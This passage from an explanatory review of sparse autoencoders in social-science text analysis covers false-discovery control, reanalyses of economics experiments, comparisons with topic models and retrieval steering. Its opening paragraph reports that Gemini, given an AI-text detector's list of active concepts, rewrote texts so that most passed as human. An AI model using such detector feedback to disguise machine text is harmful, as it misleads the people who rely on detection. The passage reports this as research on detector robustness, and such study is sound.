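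The list of labels also helps people evade detection. When Gemini received a general request to make AI texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of them passed as human. When it received the detector's list of active concepts, updated over three rounds, between 60% and 100% passed, with less than 40% of the tokens changed.

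## Surveys and randomised experiments with control of false discoveries

Social scientists often ask people to explain something in their own words, in a survey or at the end of an experiment, and end up with a few hundred short answers. That is too few to train an SAE with many latents, and setting half aside for a final test would leave little to search. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025, revised September 2026) proposes running the answers through a pretrained SAE and testing every latent, and uses this method to reanalyse several economics experiments.

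### Why testing every latent misleads

A test at the 5% level flags a difference if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. This is reasonable for a single test, but suppose, as Carlson does, that a researcher tests 10,000 concepts and the treatment affects 100 of them. Even if the tests detect all 100, they will also flag about 495 of the other 9,900. About 83% of the 595 flagged concepts are then false discoveries. If the tests detect only half of the real effects, the false share rises to 91%. Reading the labels won't reveal which discoveries are false, because a language model can describe an irrelevant latent just as well as a relevant one.

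Movva and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to 20 hypotheses. With 10,000 tests, the same correction requires a p-value below 0.000005, and only very large effects will pass in a sample of a few hundred texts.

### Carlson's four steps

The method first converts each text into a binarised SAE embedding, in which a latent counts as present if it activates on any token. Carlson used a Temporal SAE, a variant meant to separate meaning from grammar, on layer 12 of a Gemma model. Carlson merged latents with identical published descriptions and dropped those that never activated, which left 4,697 to 5,548 concepts per experiment. The SAE's developers had trained it on other text, so the answers under study did not influence which concepts it measures.

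The next step is to state one null hypothesis per latent. In an experiment, it says that the treatment does not change how often the latent is active. Let $Y_{ij}(1)$ be 1 if latent $j$ would be active in person $i$'s text with the treatment, and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_{ij}(0)$ be the same without the treatment. The null hypothesis is

$$\theta_j = E[Y_{ij}(1) - Y_{ij}(0)] = 0$$

Nobody observes both values for the same person, but with random assignment the difference between the two groups' shares estimates $\theta_j$ without bias.

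A program then tests all the hypotheses together, using a procedure that limits false discoveries.

Only the latents that pass need labels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reads the ten answers that activate a latent most strongly, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. Like Jiang and colleagues, Carlson relabels the latents for every dataset instead of relying on published labels. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, then reads the answers in the held-out 10% to 20% of the data and uses the label to guess whether the latent is active in each one. Carlson counts a label as good if more than 75% of the guesses are right.

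Accuracy is a lenient standard for rare latents. If a latent is active in 5% of the answers, a label that never applies is right 95% of the time. Carlson defines precision and recall, which would reveal such a label, but reports only accuracy. The held-out part of the smallest dataset also has only about 30 emails, so a score of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15.

### Allowing a few false discoveries

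The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery. The k-familywise error rate is the probability of making $k$ or more. If $F$ is the number of false discoveries,

$$k\text{-FWER} = P(F \ge k)$$

With $k = 1$ the two are the same. Carlson mostly uses $k = 5$ and keeps the probability at or below 5%. A researcher who makes 17 discoveries this way can be fairly confident that at least 13 are real. Someone looking for ideas to follow up may accept a few false leads in order to find many more real ones.

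In a simple version of the correction, each of $M$ concepts has to reach a p-value below $0.05k/M$. With $k = 5$, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 0.25. The chance of five or more is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the expected number above 0.25. For 5,420 concepts, the threshold is about 0.000046, which is less strict than the 0.000009 required when $k = 1$.

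This simple rule assumes the worst about how the tests depend on each other. Many latents are active in the same texts, so their chance differences rise and fall together, and 50 latents that all respond to news articles are closer to one test than to 50. Carlson estimates the dependence by resampling. Let $X_{ij}$ be text $i$'s contribution to the estimated effect on latent $j$, and $\bar{X}_j$ the average contribution. The program draws a random number $\xi_i$ from a normal distribution for each of the $n$ texts and computes, for every latent,

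$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar{X}_j)$$

Subtracting the average removes any real effect, so $S_j$ indicates how far an estimate can deviate by chance. Each text has the same $\xi_i$ for all latents, so latents that are correlated in the data are also correlated in the simulation. The program records the $k$-th largest $|S_j|$ in each of many simulations, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of these records exceed. The threshold is lower for $k = 5$ than for $k = 1$ because it depends on the fifth-largest chance result instead of the largest.

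The tests also run in rounds, following the step-down procedure in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (Romano and Wolf, 2007). After the first round, the program removes the latents that passed and computes a new threshold for the rest, which is usually lower because fewer candidates remain. Up to $k - 1$ of the latents that passed may be false discoveries, so the program puts back the $k - 1$ that would raise the threshold most. It stops when no more latents pass.

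Romano and Wolf studied a fixed number of hypotheses with a growing sample. Carlson proves that the procedure still works when concepts far outnumber texts, but only for large samples and small $k$. The proof requires $k^8 \log^5(Mn)/n$ to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. For 138 emails ($n$) and 5,435 concepts ($M$), this quantity is about 3,300 even with $k = 1$. The theory therefore gives little assurance for such a small sample, though the test may still work there.

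A practical check is to assign the texts at random to imaginary treatment groups, so that any discovery is false, and see whether the procedure makes too many discoveries. In the police funding experiment described below, Carlson could raise $k$ above 1,700 before it did.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. Carlson argues that the usual methods for this rely on assumptions about dependence that are implausible for latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method that gives each latent a simulated copy, called a knockoff, which has similar correlations with the other latents but no link to the outcome. A latent passes if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its copy. With a target rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 most active latents in a small language model's SAE passed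 as predictors of whether film reviews were positive. Enkhbayar simulated the copies by assuming that activations roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for numbers that are mostly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of latents carry no relevant signal, but some may have effects too small to detect.

### Whether to select latents first

HypotheSAEs shortens the list of latents before testing by keeping only those that best predict the outcome. Carlson avoids this because selection narrows the range of concepts measured, gives the researcher another choice that could be used to favour a desired result, and can discard real effects. Suppose a treatment raises the share of answers containing a concept from 0% to 4%. The concept hardly helps to predict who received the treatment, so a method that selects good predictors may leave it out. The Lasso also tends to keep only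 one of two latents that the treatment affects equally.

Movva and colleagues, however, get a list short enough to read, with fewer near-duplicates, and their final test has a less strict p-value threshold of 0.0025. Selecting on the outcome is also legitimate as long as the test uses new texts. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, had already recommended splitting the data this way for topic models. In their experiments, they found and labelled topics in one half of the answers and estimated the treatment's effects in the other half.

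The better choice depends mostly on how much text there is. Splitting the data loses almost no statistical power with 200,000 reviews, but with only 138 emails, testing every latent makes fuller use of the data. Carlson's approach still involves some choices, such as the SAE, $k$ and the rule for merging latents. Researchers could register these in advance, but Carlson did not for the reanalyses.

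### Three economics papers reanalysed

The reanalyses cover four experiments from three papers. The counts include latents whose labels scored poorly.

| Experiment | Texts | Concepts tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Reasons for opposing police cuts | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
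| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Most of the extra discoveries come from allowing a few errors. With $k = 1$, resampling found 106 effects in the first experiment, compared with 97 for the Bonferroni correction, and both methods found the same three effects in the second experiment.

The two inflation experiments come from *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* by Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026). In the first, they showed some people an expert explanation of US inflation as the result of pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day they asked everyone to explain inflation in their own words, and coded the answers by hand for 16 factors. The expert explanation raised the share of people who mentioned pent-up demand by 37.8 percentage points and lowered the share who mentioned the energy crisis by 7.9 points.

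Carlson's method replicated the rise, with a latent for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" increasing by nearly the same amount. Four latents about the war between Russia and Ukraine and three about international actors became less common, but the method found no fall in any latent specifically about energy. Carlson suggests that the explanation turned people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. Mentions of greed and of Biden taking office became more common, although the treatment text had not given either as a cause. The hand coding had missed this effect, which Carlson calls "narrative amplification". The stricter test with $k = 1$ also misses some of these discoveries.

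In the other inflation experiment, people read a news article of their choice about inflation or one about tourist attractions in Miami. With $k = 1$, the three discoveries were useless; one was the word "a" or "an" before "result". With $k = 5$, the method replicated the original finding that the news made people mention supply and demand more often. It also found that they mentioned labour shortages more often, which the original study had not reported. Since up to four of the 17 discoveries may be false, this new finding needs a separate test.

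In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) told participants about a person who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. A tweet indicated that the person had joined either before or after reading an article supporting the campaign. A count of short phrases showed that, when explaining why the person had joined, participants in the "after" group used more words such as "article", "read" and "convincing". With $k = 1$, Carlson found little more than the phrase count had. With $k = 5$, a latent for academic credentials rose by nearly 10 percentage points and one for being persuaded by arguments by just over 7. The phrase count had not revealed a role for credentials, and Bursztyn and colleagues had needed further experiments to study both explanations. The agreement between those experiments and the latents is some of the best evidence that the method finds real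 effects.

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. People with access spent 40% less time on average, and graders scored their work 18% higher. Carlson studied how the writing changed among participants asked to draft a company-wide email on a sensitive topic. Access made emails more likely to include "I hope this email finds you well", transitions such as "additionally", and language expressing understanding or reassurance. Exclamation marks and informal uses of "so", "get" and "go" became rarer. These findings are new, because the original headline results concerned time and quality. They may explain why graders preferred the emails, but Carlson did not test whether warmer or more formal language raised the grades.

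### What random assignment adds

With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before the treatment, which rules out hidden causes like the party majority behind the procedural phrases in Congress. The text is the outcome here, whereas at Upworthy it was the treatment. The difference between groups in how often a latent is active therefore estimates the effect of the treatment on that latent.

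Without random assignment, researchers have to adjust for confounders, the factors that influence both the treatment and the text. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, give the example of an AI tool that helps doctors write notes. Doctors may use it more for certain kinds of visit, and the notes from those visits would differ even without the tool. SAE latents can help with the adjustment, but only when a text contains information about the confounders. In tests on newsgroup posts, *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) reports that matching on latents reduced the bias from 0.157 to 0.021 in the setting with several classes.

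Randomised effects can still be easy to misread. About 80% of people offered ChatGPT used it, so the estimates describe the effect of having access to it rather than using it. People who repeat an expert's explanation the next day may not believe it, and Carlson suspects that some wanted to please the researchers.

Length is another possible problem, because a treatment that makes people write more can raise many latents at once. Carlson limited this by cutting the emails off at 1,500 characters, but emails below that limit can still differ in length.

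### From a latent to a finding

A rejected null hypothesis means that the treatment changed how often a latent is active, but the reader sees a claim about the concept in the label. If the latent and the concept disagree in a share $d$ of the texts, and the two groups are equally large, the effect on the concept can differ from the effect on the latent by up to $2d$. With labels that are right 75% of the time, this difference can reach 50 percentage points, while the largest effects on the police answers were about 15 points. The labels would have to be right more than 92.5% of the time to guarantee even the direction of a 15-point effect.

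This worst case requires errors that correlate with the treatment, which is possible. A latent labelled "reassurance" might also respond to the polished tone of ChatGPT's prose, and would then activate more often even if the answers offered no more reassurance. HypotheSAEs avoids this in its final step, where an LLM checks whether each text contains the stated concept. Checking 758 answers for all 162 labels would take about 123,000 judgements and cost roughly $11 at the prices in the HypotheSAEs guide. A fair test would need new answers, because the search has already used these.

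The number of discoveries also overstates the number of findings. All five discoveries about the police answers with $k = 1$ concern the article: a reference to the *Washington Post*, the word "article", reading an article, articles as persuasive sources, and what an article says. Three of the email latents respond to the same opening phrase. Carlson groups similar labels in the charts, but the totals of 162 and 128 include every latent separately. The error guarantee also applies to latents rather than distinct findings. If 13 of 17 discoveries are real, all 13 could be versions of one finding, and the four false ones could be the only surprising ones. Carlson suggests reporting the smallest $k$ at which each discovery appears, which would at least show readers which discoveries have the strongest support.

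Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2026), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, treat this overlap, which they call "effects entanglement", as a main obstacle alongside multiple testing. A larger sample can make the problem worse, because even a latent that responds only slightly to the affected concept will eventually become significant. Their procedure, Neural Effect Search, looks for effects recursively and stratifies the data as it goes. They applied it to a real trial in ecology. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, avoid long lists by using a language model to help describe the differences between groups in a few themes that should not overlap. They then estimate the effects using held-out texts. This gives cleaner findings, but a short list of themes is more likely to miss something unexpected.

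### Surveys without an experiment

Carlson also reanalysed a survey by Stantcheva (2024) in which 428 people completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". Of 1,173 concepts, 186 passed the test with $k = 5$. The null hypothesis was that nobody in the population would express the concept. A single clear example disproves this, so the number of discoveries is not very informative, and the estimated frequencies are more useful. The method recovered most of Stantcheva's categories, including greed, government spending and supply chains. It also found expressions of uncertainty or ignorance in over a third of the answers, which the original keyword coding had not recorded. Before the search, Carlson removed the half of the SAE's latents most often active in general text, because many of them respond to ordinary grammar.

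Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026), in *In your own words*, trained small SAEs on answers from 1,004 people in the US who described their race, gender and sexual orientation. Each SAE had 32 latents, with four active per answer, and produced 26 to 28 usable themes. A language model then marked which themes each answer contained, so the later analysis used the stated concepts instead of the latents. On a sample of 24 themes, the median agreement with human readers was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but for gender it was only 0.54. A manual check also found that the SAEs had missed some themes, such as discrimination, which appeared in 5% of the sampled answers about race. Using 64 latents recovered many of the missing themes but produced more duplicates.

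Wang and colleagues limited multiple testing by testing all the themes together. For each type of identity and each outcome, such as mental health or life satisfaction, they ran one test of whether the themes explained more than standard categories such as "Asian" or "straight". They controlled the false discovery rate at 5% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a less strict threshold further down the list. For race, adding the themes multiplied the explained variation (adjusted $R^2$) by 1.5 for mental health and 1.9 for physical health.

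People who wrote about not fully belonging to their racial group reported worse health. Wang and colleagues call such associations exploratory and non-causal, since poor health could affect how people describe themselves, or something else could affect both. They trained the SAEs without the health data, which protects against choosing themes to fit the outcomes, but they used the same 1,004 people to form the themes and to test them.

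## Comparisons with topic models, word counts and dictionaries

Most of the methods that the previous sections compared with sparse autoencoders were recent. Social scientists have studied speeches, headlines and survey answers for decades by counting words, and many still do.

### Three ways of counting words

In text analysis, a dictionary is a list of words that stand for a category, such as negative emotion. A program calculates the percentage of a text's words that are on the list, so a 12-word headline with two negative words scores 17%. Researchers choose the list beforehand, so they are testing an idea they already have.

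An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. N-gram contrasts do search for something unknown, namely the phrases that one group uses more than another. Suppose each party in Congress speaks a million words, and Democrats say "oil companies" 90 times and Republicans 30 times. The ratio is 3, but counts of 3 and 1 would give the same ratio and mean very little. A common remedy is to divide the logarithm of the ratio by its standard error:

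$$\frac{\log(90/30)}{\sqrt{1/90 + 1/30}} = 5.2$$

For counts of 3 and 1, the result is 0.95. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn's widely used Fightin' Words method also adds a prior to the counts, which keeps rare phrases from dominating the list.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, is the classic topic model. It assumes that every document came about in the following way. Nature first draws a mix of topics $\theta$ for the document, for example 70% service and 30% food, and a number of words. For each word, it picks a topic according to the mix and then a word according to that topic's own distribution. If $B_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, the probability of seeing $w$ at any position is

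$$P(w \mid \theta) = \sum_k \theta_k B_{k,w}$$

If "waiter" has a probability of 0.05 in the service topic and 0.001 in the food topic, it should make up about 3.5% of this review's words. Fitting the model means finding the topics and mixes that best account for the words. The topics come without names, so a person reads each topic's most probable words and decides what they have in common. Carlson notes that the latents of an SAE also start out unnamed.

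Topic models, word counts and dictionaries are transparent, since anyone can read the list of words and repeat the count. They also cost almost nothing to run. Topic models have established quality tests, in which raters judge how closely a topic's top words belong together or try to spot a word inserted from a different topic. But all three tools lack context. Peng and colleagues argue that SAE latents could express the range of concepts in a text more precisely than keywords and topic models do.

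### Deriving the SAE loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that SAEs and topic models are closely related. They modify LDA's generative model so that it produces an embedding instead of a list of words.

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Draw a mix of topics for the document | Draw a mix of topics for the document |
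| Length | Draw a number of words | Draw a number of contributions |
| Each item | Pick a topic, then a word from it | Pick a topic, then a direction close to the topic's own, and a strength |
| Result | Word counts | The sum of all contributions plus noise |

The SAE loss follows from this story under three assumptions. First, the contributions are very numerous and very small, but add up to a finite total. Second, all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction. Third, given the document's mix, the total strengths of its topics are independent of each other.

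Adding up the contributions topic by topic leaves one number per topic, its total strength $z_k$. If the topic directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the embedding is

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon$$

Apart from the offset, this is how an SAE's decoder rebuilds its input. The noise $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$.

Nobody observes $z$, so the task is to find the most probable $z$ for a given $x$. By Bayes' rule, its probability is proportional to the probability of $x$ given $z$, multiplied by the prior probability of $z$. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the most probable $z$ is the one that makes the sum smallest. To state the prior, Girrbach and Akata write $z = s\theta$, where $s$ is the total strength of all topics and $\theta$ is the mix. They give $s$ a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$ and rate $r$, and $\theta$ a Dirichlet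 distribution with one parameter $\alpha_k$ per topic. The sum is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wz \rVert_2^2 + rs + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ equal 1, both logarithms drop out. Strengths are never negative, so $s$ is simply the L1 norm of $z$, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wz \rVert_2^2 + r\lVert z \rVert_1$$

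Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the older SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2 r$. In this model, the sparsity penalty should therefore be larger when embeddings are noisy or topics are weak.

The argument has some weaknesses. Girrbach and Akata rely on a large $\kappa$ to say that the strengths in a document reflect its topic mix, but then set $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the L1 penalty. The loss is therefore exact for their simplified model but only loosely tied to the full model. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 makes all mixes equally likely, so with thousands of topics, a typical mix would spread thinly over nearly all of them, unlike a sparse code. A Dirichlet prior also cannot express that two particular topics tend to occur together, although Jiang and colleagues used latents to find such pairs.

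TopK SAEs, the kind used in HypotheSAEs, replace the assumption about many small contributions with a fixed number of active topics. Finding the best set of active topics would mean searching an enormous number of combinations, so the encoder approximates it by choosing the $k$ largest scores.

The same L1 loss follows from simpler assumptions: an embedding is a sum of directions with independent, exponentially distributed strengths, plus Gaussian noise. This derivation is a good reason to use SAEs as topic models, but it doesn't prove that every latent is a theme, because the directions could also stand for tones of voice or grammatical forms.

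Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that jointly explain a text, not a means of controlling a language model one latent at a time. This agrees with the poor steering results described earlier. But their derivation does not deal with models that generate text, so evidence about whether individual latents can control a model has to come from experiments.

### From latents to topics

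An SAE has too many latents to serve as a list of topics, and standard tests of topic models require lists of words. Girrbach and Akata add two steps to a trained SAE and call the result SAE-TM. First they learn a word distribution for each latent, using almost the same formula as LDA:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = 0.3\,P_0(w) + 0.7\sum_k \theta_k B_{k,w}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is latent $k$'s share of the text's total activation, and $P_0$ is the overall frequency of each word, which accounts for words that are common everywhere. The program adjusts $B$ to make the actual words of the texts as probable as possible. It then represents each latent by an average of the word vectors of its most probable words, groups similar latents by k-means clustering, and merges their word distributions. An analyst who wants 200 topics instead of 50 repeats only the merging.

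The evaluation compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. Phi-4, a language model, gave the ratings and tried to identify the intruder among six words, a task on which random guessing would score 17%. Diversity measures how much the topics' word lists differ. The table shows averages over the five datasets for SAE-TM and five of the eight baselines.

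| Model | 50 topics: intruder / rating / diversity | 500 topics: intruder / rating / diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3 / 77.3 / 3.67 | 40.5 / 71.2 / 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 / 69.8 / 3.87 | 21.7 / 17.7 / 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9 / 70.2 / 3.24 | 31.8 / 50.8 / 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7 / 69.1 / 3.36 | 31.1 / 59.6 / 3.13 |
| FASTopic | 32.3 / 56.1 / 2.92 | 28.1 / 51.3 / 2.97 |
| ETM | 21.7 / 28.4 / 3.08 | 19.2 / 15.6 / 3.34 |

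SAE-TM had the most coherent topics at every number of topics and was second to TSCTM in diversity. Its lead over CombinedTM was less uniform than the averages suggest. CombinedTM did better on the intruder test for newsgroup posts with 200 or more topics and for restaurant reviews with 200. But it scored no better than guessing on tweets with 50 topics, and its score on restaurant reviews collapsed with 300 topics before recovering with 500. SAE-TM never failed like this, which accounts for much of its advantage.

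A coherent topic can still be a poor match for a document. When given a text and one of its active topics, Phi-4 rated the topic as relevant only 38% of the time for SAE-TM and 29% for AVITM, the best baseline. Girrbach and Akata explain that active topics are often broad and hard to recognise in a single text. They also warn that activation strength does not always match a topic's importance, and that embeddings contain information about sentiment, length and style. A topic's share of the activation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the text is devoted to it.

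The comparison includes neither the original LDA nor BERTopic. Girrbach and Akata left out BERTopic because it gives each document at most one topic. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) calls this single membership, as opposed to LDA's mixed membership.

### SAE latents inside existing topic models

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, tested LDA, BERTopic and ETM, and adapted all three to use SAE latents in place of words. They passed each document through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents, then counted the tokens on which each latent was strongly active. Each resulting topic is a list of latent labels.

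Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America" illustrates the difference. Ordinary LDA assigned it a religious topic and two broad poetic ones. The version with latents also assigned it the religious topic, but its other two topics were one about history and civic life and one about race and cultural identity.

To compare word lists with lists of labels, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document with the topics from two models and asked which topics captured it better. They turned the choices into Elo ratings. Versions with latents beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. The rating gap was widest on short Reddit comments, poems and stories, where it averaged 195 points, equivalent to being chosen about three times out of four. In a check with 68 people on two datasets, human and model ratings agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.76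 and 0.95.

The result was reversed on summaries of congressional bills, where LDA's keywords beat the latent labels by 192 points, apparently because the labels were less specific than terms from the bills. When a language model first rewrote both kinds of list as a sentence, the version with latents led by 60 points. Raters also judged latents less favourably on coherence. A word-based model had the most closely related top terms on all five standard datasets, although versions with latents led on the three harder ones.

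Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the latents produced new topics or new descriptions of old ones. On bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the topics from the latent version of LDA had a correlation of at least 0.5 across documents with an ordinary LDA topic. Almost none did on Reddit comments and poems. This suggests that an SAE mostly finds what LDA would have found in conventional documents with plain subject matter. The low correlations on Reddit comments are harder to interpret, because they may partly reflect LDA's poor performance on short texts.

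Zheng and colleagues also tested whether their topics could steer Gemma's output. They added a weighted combination of a topic's latents to the model's activations and had a judge pick the most on-topic text from equal numbers of steered and unsteered ones. The judge picked a steered text between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. Using all of a topic's latents had a larger effect than using the top one, five or ten. These results fit the idea that single latents steer weakly, but they contradict any broader claim that themes cannot be used for steering. However, the test was undemanding because it did not compare steering with a simple prompt. About 80% of the steered texts the judge picked also came from the three strongest settings, which made the text noticeably less natural by the model's own measure.

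Neither group compared its method with a topic model in which a language model reads the documents. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that one such method, TopicGPT, performs well, but ruled it out because of its cost.

### Phrases in Congress and emotions in headlines

It matters more to a social scientist whether an SAE finds anything that word counts missed. Movva and colleagues tested this on two well-studied datasets.

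The comparison on congressional speeches used 300 two- and three-word phrases that Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had published as characteristic of Republican or Democratic speakers, 150 for each party. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses from a run in which 100 were requested raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant in a regression that included the phrase counts.

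The comparison shows that the hypotheses contain information that the 300 phrases do not. Because the list was fixed and short, it doesn't show that an SAE beats n-grams in general. A regression that selected from every phrase in the training speeches would probably have scored higher than 0.61.

The SAE has a clearer advantage over phrase counts in the meaning its hypotheses convey. The phrase "oil companies" is associated with Democrats, but the count alone doesn't show whether they were defending or attacking the companies. The corresponding SAE hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies or the industry's practices. Another hypothesis concerns criticism of government spending abroad while needs at home go unmet, which no short phrase could capture. However, the SAE's hypothesis about "I ask unanimous consent" describes an n-gram, which a text search would find more reliably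 than an LLM judge.

Earlier studies of the Upworthy headlines relied on dictionaries. Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that negative words raised the click rate and positive words lowered it, and Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) adds that sad words worked better than angry or frightening ones. Banerjee and Urminsky (2024), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, found that many textual cues from earlier research and industry advice matter, but that the advice is not always a useful guide to whether they help or hurt. They also linked words from a dictionary of emotional intensity to more engagement.

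Movva and colleagues found more specific versions of these patterns. Headlines about embarrassing or uncomfortable situations won 16 percentage points more often, and those about a confrontation with offensive behaviour won 9 points more often. Of the concepts reported earlier, efforts that help a community are also narrower than positive words, and surprise or shock is narrower than emotional intensity. An editor can act on these more easily than on a score for negativity. But this compares only how the patterns are worded. Movva and colleagues did not put the dictionary scores and their concepts into one regression, so nobody knows how much the specific versions add to the general ones.

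They did run that regression with the five hypotheses from *Words that work* (Batista and Ross, 2024), which combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments. The AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 SAE hypotheses stayed significant. Part of the difference comes from comparing 15 concepts with five. Statistical significance is also a weak test of novelty, because some of the SAE hypotheses closely resemble earlier findings. Batista and Ross had already reported that a focus on positive human behaviour lowers engagement, and that mentions of multimedia such as videos matter.

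Batista and Ross tested their hypotheses on 1,600 headline experiments and more than 5,000 social media posts. Mentions of multimedia raised engagement in one setting and lowered it in the other. The SAE's findings may also depend on the setting. The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found, for mentions of photographs or images, comes from a single website, and they cannot tell from held-out headlines on that website whether the effect would reverse elsewhere.

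### When to prefer the older tool

A researcher who wants to test a known idea that depends on particular words has little reason to train an SAE. Word counts are exact, and the same word list will give the same scores on the same texts in ten years. The usual version of HypotheSAEs relies on an embedding model and a judge that a company runs on its servers and can change or withdraw. Saving the judge's answers and using models with downloadable weights reduces this problem, but a reader still can't check a judgement by hand as easily as a word count.

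Carlson also argues for SAEs on grounds of replicability. Hand coding involves many choices about what to measure, and researchers don't always document them. A pretrained SAE leaves fewer choices. It is also quick to use, and each of Carlson's reanalyses took about an hour on a rented graphics card. The replicability argument is good against undocumented hand coding but weaker against a published dictionary, which leaves no choices once the researcher has picked it.

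Scores from the newer method are often more valid, meaning that they measure the concept they are named after. A negativity dictionary would probably count "war" and "cancer" against the headline "This dad won his war on cancer", and most word lists ignore the "not" in "not bad". A judge that reads the whole sentence should make fewer of these mistakes. But if other researchers have checked a dictionary against human ratings on similar texts, its errors are known, whereas nobody has yet measured the errors for a concept newly found with an SAE. With either method, the researcher needs people to code a sample of the texts being studied.

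Changing tools does not remove confounding. The national parks example in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* comes from a 2013 study by Taddy, which used phrase counts. The SAE's selection of procedural phrases from Congress is the same kind of mistake.

LDA or BERTopic will usually be enough for a first overview of long documents with distinct subjects, such as bills. The case for an SAE is strongest when texts are short, when tone or stance matters more than subject, and when nobody has a good list of words to start from.

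The two approaches also work well in sequence. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, formed hypotheses about the Upworthy headlines from earlier literature and an exploratory part of the data, then published them as a registered plan before running the main test. An SAE could widen the exploratory search in such a study, and if a few phrases capture the resulting concept, the registered test could simply count them.

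## Clustering and retrieval with SAE embeddings

Grouping texts and retrieving those with a given property both require a measure of how similar two texts are. For dense embeddings, this is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it tends to reflect subject matter. Someone who wants to group customer complaints by tone can't remove the product from a dense embedding, because no single entry represents it. Each entry of an SAE embedding corresponds to a labelled latent, so the analyst can keep the latents about tone and drop the rest.

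### Steering a search

Researchers first used this kind of control on search engines, which embed a query and return the documents with the nearest embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues encoded the query with an SAE, changed the activations of some latents from $z_i$ to $z'_i$, and decoded the result. The decoder only adds up columns, so this shifts the reconstructed query $\hat{q}$ along the directions $w_i$ of the edited latents:

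$$\hat{q}' = \hat{q} + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\,w_i$$

They tried this on 50 literature queries in machine learning and 50 in astronomy. For each query they set one active latent to zero, raised an unrelated one, and retrieved ten papers. A language model then compared the old and new results and picked which of five concepts had gained or lost weight. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to make the same change. When both methods moved the query equally far (a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original), editing the latents gave about 20% higher accuracy. However, they picked the latents at random from those with very reliable labels. The test therefore measures how precisely a user can steer a search, not whether steering helps anyone find better papers.

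Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, tested how much search quality the latents preserve. The usual reconstruction loss treats each text separately, so a small error can change which document lies nearest to a query. They added a loss term that penalises changes in how a query's scores are spread over its documents. They measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. On MS MARCO, a standard collection of 8.8 million web passages, the original embeddings scored 0.361. Searching with 128 active latents per text scored 0.331 with the extra loss term and 0.276 without it. On datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many kinds of search, the drop was larger, from 0.370 to 0.298. The SAE was trained on MS MARCO, so this is an early sign that accuracy falls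 on unfamiliar text.

Kang and colleagues could also steer retrieval results. For the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising a latent about jobs and salaries increased the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Raising a latent about learning and growth increased the number of passages on that topic from three to five. The count rose in nine of their ten published examples. But some of their labels would mislead a user. A passage about the hourly fees of divorce lawyers activated a latent labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which seems to confuse tennis courts with courts of law.

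### Choosing what the clusters are about

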